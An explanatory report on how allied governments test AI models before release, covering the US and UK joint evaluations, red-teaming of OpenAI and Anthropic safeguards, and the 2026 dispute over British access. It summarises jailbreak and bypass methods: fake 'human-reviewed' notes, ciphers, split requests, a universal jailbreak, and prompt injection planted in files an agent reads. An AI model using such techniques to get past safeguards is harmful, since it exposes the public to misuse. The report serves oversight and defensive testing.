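# How allied governments share access to AI models before release: order, exclusivity and joint testing

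## Which governments test unreleased models, and for what purpose

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model, before its release, by someone outside the company that developed it. Governments have been building teams for this work since late 2023. The teams look mostly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks. Most of the companies that develop the models they want to test are American, so British or Japanese officials usually have to get a model from a foreign firm, often while the US government is asking for it too.

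A developer may have a testable model only a few weeks before launch. If several governments want access in those weeks, somebody has to decide who goes first, whether the others wait, and whether one government may use another's results instead of its own. No treaty settles these questions. Britain and the United States get access through voluntary agreements with individual companies, and the testing bodies want the models for different reasons.

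### How a test works and what it requires

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tests models. The institute wrote it before February 2025, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The tests that need the fewest resources are automated. In some, staff give the model a set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against rubrics written by human experts. In others, they give the model software tools and check whether it can find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists may then probe the model by hand. Studies with human subjects take the longest to design and run. They compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

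The institute arranged these methods in three tiers. A light, automated round takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. A standard round adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. The most intensive round, with full expert probing and sometimes a human study, can take several weeks, and the institute reserves it for large jumps in ability or worrying results from a lighter round. To save time, staff design and review their experiments and draft the report before they receive the model. The institute judged the science too immature for an outside tester to give confident assurance that a system is safe, so it did not regard the outcome as a certificate.

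How much a tester can learn depends on the form of access. The simplest form is to send queries to the developer's servers, much as a paying customer does, so that the model never leaves the company. But a model in its release form refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model can do. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-off version, in which the developer has reduced or removed refusals and misuse filters. The AI Security Institute wanted both this version and the release version, along with the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). It needs both versions to measure how much the model can do and how much of that an attacker could get past the safeguards.

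Querying a model has a drawback for the tester too, because every question passes through the company's machines. A company that kept the questions could train later models on them, which would spoil the test, and the institute has argued for guarantees that companies will not log its work. Some questions are also secret because they draw on what a government knows about weapons or its adversaries. One remedy is to run a copy of the model inside a government facility, so that the questions stay there. The developer then takes on the risk of having its most valuable asset on someone else's premises. Handing over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gives the most access, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. Running a copy in a secure facility does not require handing over the weights if the developer's own staff keep control of the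 files.

### From Bletchley Park to five agreements

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and his government founded its testing institute the same month. The United States set up a counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding so that their institutes could develop and run tests together. The memorandum gave neither institute a right of access to any company's model, so each still needed the developer's consent.

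The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre then renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

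NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, though NIST did not say whether any developer hands over weights for this testing.

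### The testing bodies and their mandates

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its task is to find out what advanced models can do and to tell governments, including policymakers in allied countries, so that they can keep the public safe. Besides weapons and cyber attacks, it studies whether models behave as their makers intend, whether people can keep control of models that do not, and how models might influence people's views.

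UK AISI cannot compel a company to share anything. In their opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. They doubt that this goodwill is secure because the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from the institute. The White House reportedly dropped the request 17 days later.

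The institute has money and staff instead of legal power. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for it (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). According to the annual report that DSIT (2026) published in July, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. A developer that works with UK AISI gets the attention of a large specialist team at no charge, which is probably a good part of why the goodwill has lasted.

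CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements, but its evaluations concentrate on national security. The secretary of commerce has made it industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests money to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse the leading Chinese models. CAISI's work also has a commercial purpose, as NIST presents the expansion as a way to speed "global adoption of American AI". An allied government has good reason to value CAISI's measurements of biological or cyber risk, but less reason to assume that CAISI will test for everything that worries people in London or Brussels.

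CAISI, the American centre, is much smaller than UK AISI. NIST put CAISI's existing funding at $11 million and asked Congress for $16 million more in fiscal 2027, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave the total as $28 million, apparently because it added the increase to the sum Congress enacted for 2026, before an adjustment for inflation. The request would pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Even if Congress granted the full request, CAISI would have less than half of UK AISI's yearly funding. The funding comparison somewhat understates American testing capacity, since CAISI also draws on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from other agencies who may take part in its evaluations.

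CAISI's position is less settled than UK AISI's. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its director, Chris Fall, resigned the next month after three months in office, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the Associated Press found that staff had begun to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its agreements and budget papers use the old name.

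ABC News' version of the same story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Yet in the budget request, NIST set a target of eight published evaluation reports in fiscal 2027 if Congress granted the increase, and four if it did not. When CAISI publishes nothing, allied governments can learn what it found only through a private channel, if they have one.

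American security agencies also test models, for cyber defence. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian government networks, to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse, in which agencies and companies find software vulnerabilities and coordinate the repairs. These agencies have a use for models beyond measuring them. Attackers can exploit a model that finds software flaws, but defenders who get it earlier can use it to fix those flaws first.

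The EU's AI Office is the only regulator among these bodies. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can make legal demands on companies, while UK AISI and CAISI can only ask. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, ten other countries, including France and Japan, have similar institutes, several of which Britain helped set up.

### What each body wants from the same model

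If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the NSA and CISA will want it as early as possible and will want few others to have it, because their advantage comes from having it first. Each additional organisation that receives the model is another place from which it might leak before the flaws are fixed.

UK AISI, by contrast, will want the model early because a developer can act on its findings only while there is still time to change the safeguards or delay the launch. Its measurements of the model's abilities are just as accurate if an American team is testing the model in the same week. Exclusive access therefore has almost no value for a research institute, but it has real value for a cyber defender, and much of the disagreement over access follows from this difference. CAISI's daily work resembles UK AISI's, but many of the people it answers to, and some of those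 who join its tests, think as the security agencies do.

The AI Office instead checks whether the company has met its duties under European law. It has less need to be the first to get access to a model, but it needs evidence that will hold up if the company contests a decision, so a summary of another government's classified test would be of little use.

A testing body's mandate also affects who sees its results. UK AISI shares its findings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. CAISI's agreements provide for sharing information with experts across the US government and with developers, who can then make voluntary improvements to their products. The NSA's assessments start out classified. The executive order allows them to be shared with developers and researchers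 "as appropriate", but does not list foreign governments among the recipients. A developer that reports a weakness to a research institute gets help fixing it, but the AI Office, which is a regulator, could use the same report as evidence in an enforcement case. Companies can therefore be expected to speak more freely to the institute, and they may also ask what it passes on to the AI Office.

### Taking turns, working in parallel and working together

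Suppose a developer has a model ready on 1 June and plans to release it on 1 July. Country A and Country B each want three weeks to examine it thoroughly.

In sequential testing, one government finishes before the next begins. If government A tests from 1 to 21 June, government B starts on 22 June and has nine days before the release. On the British institute's timetable, that is enough for a light automated round and perhaps a standard one, but not an intensive one. To give B its full three weeks, the developer would have to delay the release until 13 July.

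In parallel testing, both governments test the model from 1 to 21 June, using their own methods and reporting separately. No launch is delayed, and the developer still has nine days to act on their findings. But its engineers must support two foreign teams at once, and both teams may spend the first week on largely the same questions.

In a joint evaluation, the governments coordinate their tests and report the results together. Government A might run the biological tests and government B the cyber tests, or both might run the same task and compare scores. They must show each other at least part of their methods and agree on what the results mean before the model launches.

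An exclusive access period can prevent other governments from testing a model before its release. Suppose government A has exclusive access throughout June, and the developer plans to release the model on 1 July. Even if A finishes testing on 10 June, government B still cannot start. If the release goes ahead on schedule, B first gets access on the same day as everyone else. B could then use A's results in place of some or all of its own tests (reliance), if A is willing to share them and tested for the things B cares about.

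## What joint government tests have done and found

The American and British institutes have jointly published two evaluations of models they tested before release. The first, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second, a month later, covered OpenAI's o1. These evaluations are still the most detailed public record of two governments examining the same unreleased model. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the testing.

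### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which became CAISI in 2025) and UK AISI had access to it beforehand, for a period they describe only as limited, and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the technical report behind it became public on 19 November, four weeks after the launch.

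In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI describe tests in four domains: biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the new model with three that customers could already use (the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview), though not every test included all three. The comparison helps show how much a new model adds to what an attacker can already get.

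US AISI tested the new Sonnet's biological abilities with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks such as reading DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. The benchmark's creators had also given it to PhD-level experts. Sonnet did clearly worse than the experts on three of the five question sets and about as well on reading tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences once it had software for handling them. UK AISI also assessed the model's biological abilities but chose not to publish its findings.

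Both institutes published cyber results. US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, each with a hidden flag to find. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private ones that the model was less likely to have seen in training. Experts graded the UK tasks by the skill a person would need. The "technical non-expert" level fits a software engineer who knows little about security, while an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. Few tasks were above apprentice level.

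UK AISI's specialists also worked by hand on several tasks that the model had failed, to find out how much help it needed. On one apprentice task, the model could not write a working exploit even after they gave it the right strategy and skeleton code.

To test the model on software and AI development, US AISI gave it nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an AI agent tries to improve a machine learning program. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% matches the best human result. UK AISI used its own suite of 14 task families, covering software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. It adapted more than half of them from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Tasks in this suite take human experts between five minutes and 20 hours.

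The last domain was safeguards. Both institutes tested the model with "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and both mostly succeeded. UK AISI also attacked the model while it was working as an agent with software tools. A simple template raised the share of harmful tasks the model complied with from 13% to 84%.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results 13 days later. They had again given OpenAI their findings before the launch. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, but left out the results.

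US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in three domains this time and did not test safeguards. They used largely the same tasks as before and added the upgraded Sonnet to the reference models. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. It also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so staff adapted their testing software to help it recover from errors. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might have scored higher.

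US security agencies were already helping with the American side of a joint test with Britain in 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the NSA and CISA assisted with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with the biology tests.

In biology, o1 fell short of the human experts on four of the five question sets and matched them on the fifth, which covered tables. US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice tests had overstated the models' ability. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

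The table below gives the main scores from both evaluations, with the best reference model's score in brackets. In the cyber rows, a task counts as solved if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench (40 challenges) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: cyber, technical non-expert | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK: cyber, apprentice | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
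| US: machine learning tasks | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The institutes' summary of the o1 cyber results gives o1 46% at apprentice level, equal to the best reference model. The detailed results and NIST's overview give 36%, so the 46% is probably an error.

### Agreement between the two institutes

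US AISI and UK AISI ranked the new Sonnet model differently on cyber tests, but each ranking depends on a single task. US AISI found it slightly behind the best reference model: it solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%), and the reference model solved 14 (35%). UK AISI found it ahead, with five of 14 apprentice tasks (36%) against four (29%). The institutes cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

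The o1 results are harder to reconcile. In the American test, o1 clearly came first. It solved every challenge that any reference model had solved and three more, all in cryptography. In the British test, it came behind the upgraded Sonnet at both levels, although UK AISI judged most of the gaps in particular skills to be within the margin of error. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Fifteen of Cybench's 40 challenges are about cryptography, which is not one of the nine skills UK AISI uses to classify its tasks. An official who read only the American results would have thought o1 a clear advance in hacking, which the British results did not show.

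US AISI's November and December results give another reason for caution. Both times, it ran its machine learning tasks on the older Sonnet, which had been on public sale since June. The model averaged 46% in November, according to the detailed table, and 30% in December. Between the two tests, US AISI had doubled the number of attempts, raised the limit on messages and capped the running time of each attempt at two hours. The 16-point drop is larger than all but one of the gaps between tested and reference models in the table above. Since one institute's score for an unchanged model can move that far in a month, a modest difference between two institutes' scores is weak evidence about the model.

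The institutes came closest to running the same test when they attacked Sonnet's safeguards. Both used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. US AISI took two of its four attacks from UK AISI, including a private one that UK AISI had developed against the older Sonnet, and both institutes reported results for that attack. UK AISI found that the new model complied with 78% of requests at the first attempt and 98% within five. US AISI scored answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1, while under each of the four attacks at least half scored 4 or more.

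The two scales can't be converted into each other, but both institutes concluded that a determined user could get round the safeguards. This is the only finding in either evaluation that one institute reproduced with the other's method, which it could do because UK AISI had shared an attack that was not public.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes called their tests "separate but complementary". In *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the regulatory news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks and called the testing parallel. Each institute chose its own tasks, ran them and wrote up its own results. The two consulted each other on method and interpretation, built their test agents on the same basic design, and published together. That is enough to count as a joint evaluation, but they did not pool their scores or reach a common judgement of the risk. They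 also did not publish the dates of their access, so it is unclear whether the teams worked over the same days.

### Red-teaming in 2025

The o1 report appears to be the last full technical report that the two institutes published together on an unreleased model. In 2025 their published work with OpenAI and Anthropic shifted to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system's defences so that the developer can fix them. Both companies described this work on 12 September 2025.

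OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In the first, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and browses websites for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product itself after its release in July. It found two new vulnerabilities that could have let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

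CAISI's team at first thought nobody could exploit these flaws because of other protections. The team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider plants instructions that the AI agent follows. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

In the second project, from May 2025, UK AISI staff attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave them versions of the models with the safeguards off, prototypes of the safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The teams met about once a week through both launches, in July and August. Each time UK AISI found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testing started again.

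UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some identified settings that let harmful material through without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected these. Others led OpenAI to retrain some of its classifiers, the smaller models that screen inputs and outputs. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that got past the whole system took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

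Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave each institute several versions of the classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued to provide new versions afterwards. Testers got past early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also disguised requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking fragments. One universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests, led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards, because a patch for that attack would not have stopped similar attacks.

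Anthropic does not say which institute made any of these findings, so its account cannot show what the second institute added. NIST wrote in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that CAISI did its research and evaluations in partnership with UK AISI. The two institutes may well have worked together on Anthropic's systems, but they divided the OpenAI work by subject, with CAISI working on the security of the agent and UK AISI on biological misuse.

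The companies wrote both accounts and chose the examples, so the accounts probably leave out failures and disputes. But the fixes are specific, and they are better evidence of practical benefit than anything in the 2024 reports, in which the institutes measured abilities but did not report any changes developers made as a result. This kind of cooperation had weakened by September 2026, when UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

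### The international network's exercises

A larger group of governments has practised testing together on models that were easier to obtain. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the group was now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and that Britain had been appointed coordinator.

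For the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights were already public. They chose easy, well-known benchmarks to see whether three teams could get the same results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that Singapore initially scored the model at 89.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, while the Americans scored it at 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read through the transcripts, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

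On a reading test, the model's scores ranged from 73.3 in the British team's run to 82.7 in the American team's, on a measure that combines precision with completeness. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. None of the teams had made a mistake, so all three scores were valid for the test as each team had run it. A government that receives such a score from an ally therefore needs to know how hard the ally tried to get the best out of the model. The teams suggested agreeing on methods and registering them before testing starts.

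The US institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, and the members concluded that native speakers would improve such tests. They followed up on this in their second exercise, presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders of that exercise and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants, but does not list the United States.

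*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both with public weights, in ten languages. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the models in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. Another AI model graded the answers, and people from the participating institutes checked the grades in their own languages.

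Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, generally within 10 to 15% of the English result, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The lessons about method were probably more useful. Literal translation was not good enough because it could produce prompts that no real user would write, such as a Japanese prompt with an English name left in it. The grading model worked as a first pass, but people had to check its grades, particularly when an answer opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions. Most results came from a single run with few human graders, so the rankings of languages are tentative.

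The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked directly for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The United Kingdom led the other strand, on cyber operations. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

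The members were again more interested in method than in scores. Some public benchmarks use a language model to imitate the tools that an agent calls, and the model's replies vary between runs. To compare languages fairly, the team wrote tools with fixed replies by hand, which made the tests somewhat less realistic. They also had to separate safety from incompetence, since a software failure can stop an agent from completing a fraud it never refused to commit. Graders therefore marked a task as not applicable when a technical failure hid what the agent would have done.

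The United States did not take part in this exercise either, although it attended the network's meeting in Vancouver that month, according to Australia's Department of Industry. Its absence complicates any plan to share early access through the network, because the US government has the closest ties to most of the companies whose models the other governments want access to.

None of the exercises is known to have used an unreleased model. The first two used public models. Seah and colleagues do not name the two agents they tested, one of which had closed weights, but they cite each developer's statements about the languages its agent supports, which suggests that both agents had been released.

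Participation was also unequal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews every member's documented role in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya graded answers in the second exercise and wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools for the third, but nothing shows that it ran a model itself. In the cyber strand, the AI Office instead ran tests that others had designed. A country can therefore contribute for years without gaining the means to check a result on its own.

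In November 2026 Adan and colleagues counted only three published exercises, so there seem to have been none from 2026. The full reports on the second and third came out in January 2026, but the tests took place in 2025. The network has since focused on agreeing good practice. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, where members discussed automated evaluations, and NIST (2026) promised that CAISI would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network. The members have since published a best-practice document.

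### What the tests can say about sharing access

The Sonnet and o1 evaluations show that two governments can test the same unreleased American model and report to its developer before launch. The two evaluations took place within a few months of each other and involved different companies. They are not evidence that sharing access this way works better than the alternatives. Nobody has had governments test one model in turn and a similar model in parallel, then compared what they found, how long it took and how much of the developer's time it used. The institutes also did not report how many days they had with each model, or whether either company held its launch until they finished.

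The 2024 tests are also a limited precedent for more capable models. Sonnet and o1 struggled with hacking tasks above the beginner levels, so letting a second government query them exposed few secrets. A security agency could reasonably want a stricter rule for a model that can break into well-defended networks, and the 2024 tests do not show whether that rule would be right. The network's exercises do not show this either, because they used models that members could get without special permission. They tested whether institutes can work together, not whether a developer or its home government would give them early access.

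The 2025 work suggests that the length of access may matter as much as the order. OpenAI argues that continuing cooperation yields more than a single test before launch, and its two examples are consistent with that. UK AISI's reports came out of months of repeated attacks and fixes, and CAISI successfully attacked ChatGPT Agent only after its release, having studied the design beforehand. Two successes chosen by the company are weak evidence for a general rule. But if OpenAI is right, a government that has to wait its turn for one model could lose less than one excluded from the work between launches.

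## The American claim to test first and the 2026 dispute over British access

The American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 without any public dispute about who should go first. Models then became much better at hacking, and the Trump administration began to treat early access to them as a matter of national defence. By September 2026 the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them.

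### Claude Mythos Preview and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding flaws in software that the company judged it too powerful for general release. Anthropic gave it only to a handful of partners, through Project Glasswing. UK AISI tested the model that month and a newer version in May, using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The newer version completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). No model had completed the second range before.

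The cyber abilities of AI models improved faster than UK AISI had expected. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend.

Anthropic itself had warned that malicious hackers could use such a model as a weapon, and American officials grew increasingly concerned, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Unnamed officials cited in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* said that by early May the administration was discussing an executive order that would give the government first access to new frontier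 models, but a White House official dismissed the talk as "speculation".

A draft order existed within weeks. heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models* reports that Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, telling the press he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He signed a revised order on 2 June.

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the draft order with the signed version. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer passed it to other partners. The signed order allows up to 30 days, though some people in the industry wanted 14. The only other notable change BGR found gave the secretary of commerce a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry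 but considered the rest "practically the same document".

### What the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a procedure for new models. A developer begins by asking the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. After consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who heads a White House office for cyber policy, the NSA's director decides whether the model's results on the classified benchmark pass the threshold.

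If the model passes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners will receive the model next. This early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and to make critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, harder to attack.

Developers can decline to take part. The order rules out reading section 3 as requiring a licence or approval for new models. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

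Under the order, the 30 days fall before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than the public release. News reports, including O'Brien's, often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public. Under the May draft it could have had access from 3 July. A developer with no partner stage would presumably count back from the public release, but the order does not deal with that case.

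The order does not mention allied governments. UK AISI could in principle be a trusted partner, because the order does not define the term or limit it to Americans. But the only recipients it describes are domestic. Section 2 directs CISA to help get covered models to federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

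The order also does not forbid a developer to let a British team test during the 30 days. The phrase "other trusted partners" implies that partners get access only after the government. It is unclear whether an allied testing body, or the EU's AI Office, is a partner that must wait or falls outside the scheme.

### The June restriction on foreign users

Around 12 June, less than two weeks after Trump signed this voluntary scheme, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a mandatory directive barring foreign nationals from using its newly launched models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply.

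Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this a "rare" directive from the department, and *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* identifies it as an export control directive. It therefore rested on the government's power to control exports of sensitive technology, though it is unclear which provision the department used. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, which would explain why the directive applied to people according to their nationality.

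On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It later lifted the remaining controls. Kelly (2026) describes these controls as temporary in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was acting on a request, not a directive, and said publicly that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the default in the long term. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff much the same in a memo. OpenAI executives added that the voluntary framework promised in the order did not exist yet. Although the company had no legal duty to agree, the request would have been hard to refuse because the government had just forced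 a competitor to withdraw two models.

Relying on two unnamed sources, CNBC reported in July that the administration had begun to decide which companies and other organisations could use the newest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the government now had to approve the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases and said their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

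Both accounts could be partly true. A company may choose its launch date while the government has a veto over who gets the model before then. That veto would be enough to keep out a foreign testing body without another directive.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the framework, with no plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The administration finished the framework that month, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

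TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the review covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. This limit makes some sense if the review is mainly meant to control who gets a model early, since nobody can control access to a model once its weights are public. It would be an odd rule for safety testing, because a developer cannot recall published weights if a tester finds a problem after release.

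The secrecy matters to allies because the order leaves their position open, and the administration could have settled it in the framework. The framework might list UK AISI as a trusted partner, set a date after which developers may share models abroad, or leave out foreign governments, as the order does. Without the text, British officials have to rely on what Washington or the companies choose to tell them.

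### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners in Project Glasswing. The model has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic's announcement described it as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". UK AISI did not get access. Kelly, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had given access to similar American bodies and that this was the first time the company had left the British institute out of testing before a release.

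Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested. So at the start of September, OpenAI was the only one of the two companies sharing its strongest new model with the institute.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to these launches and writes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company confirmed this to him, and the request may also have covered future models.

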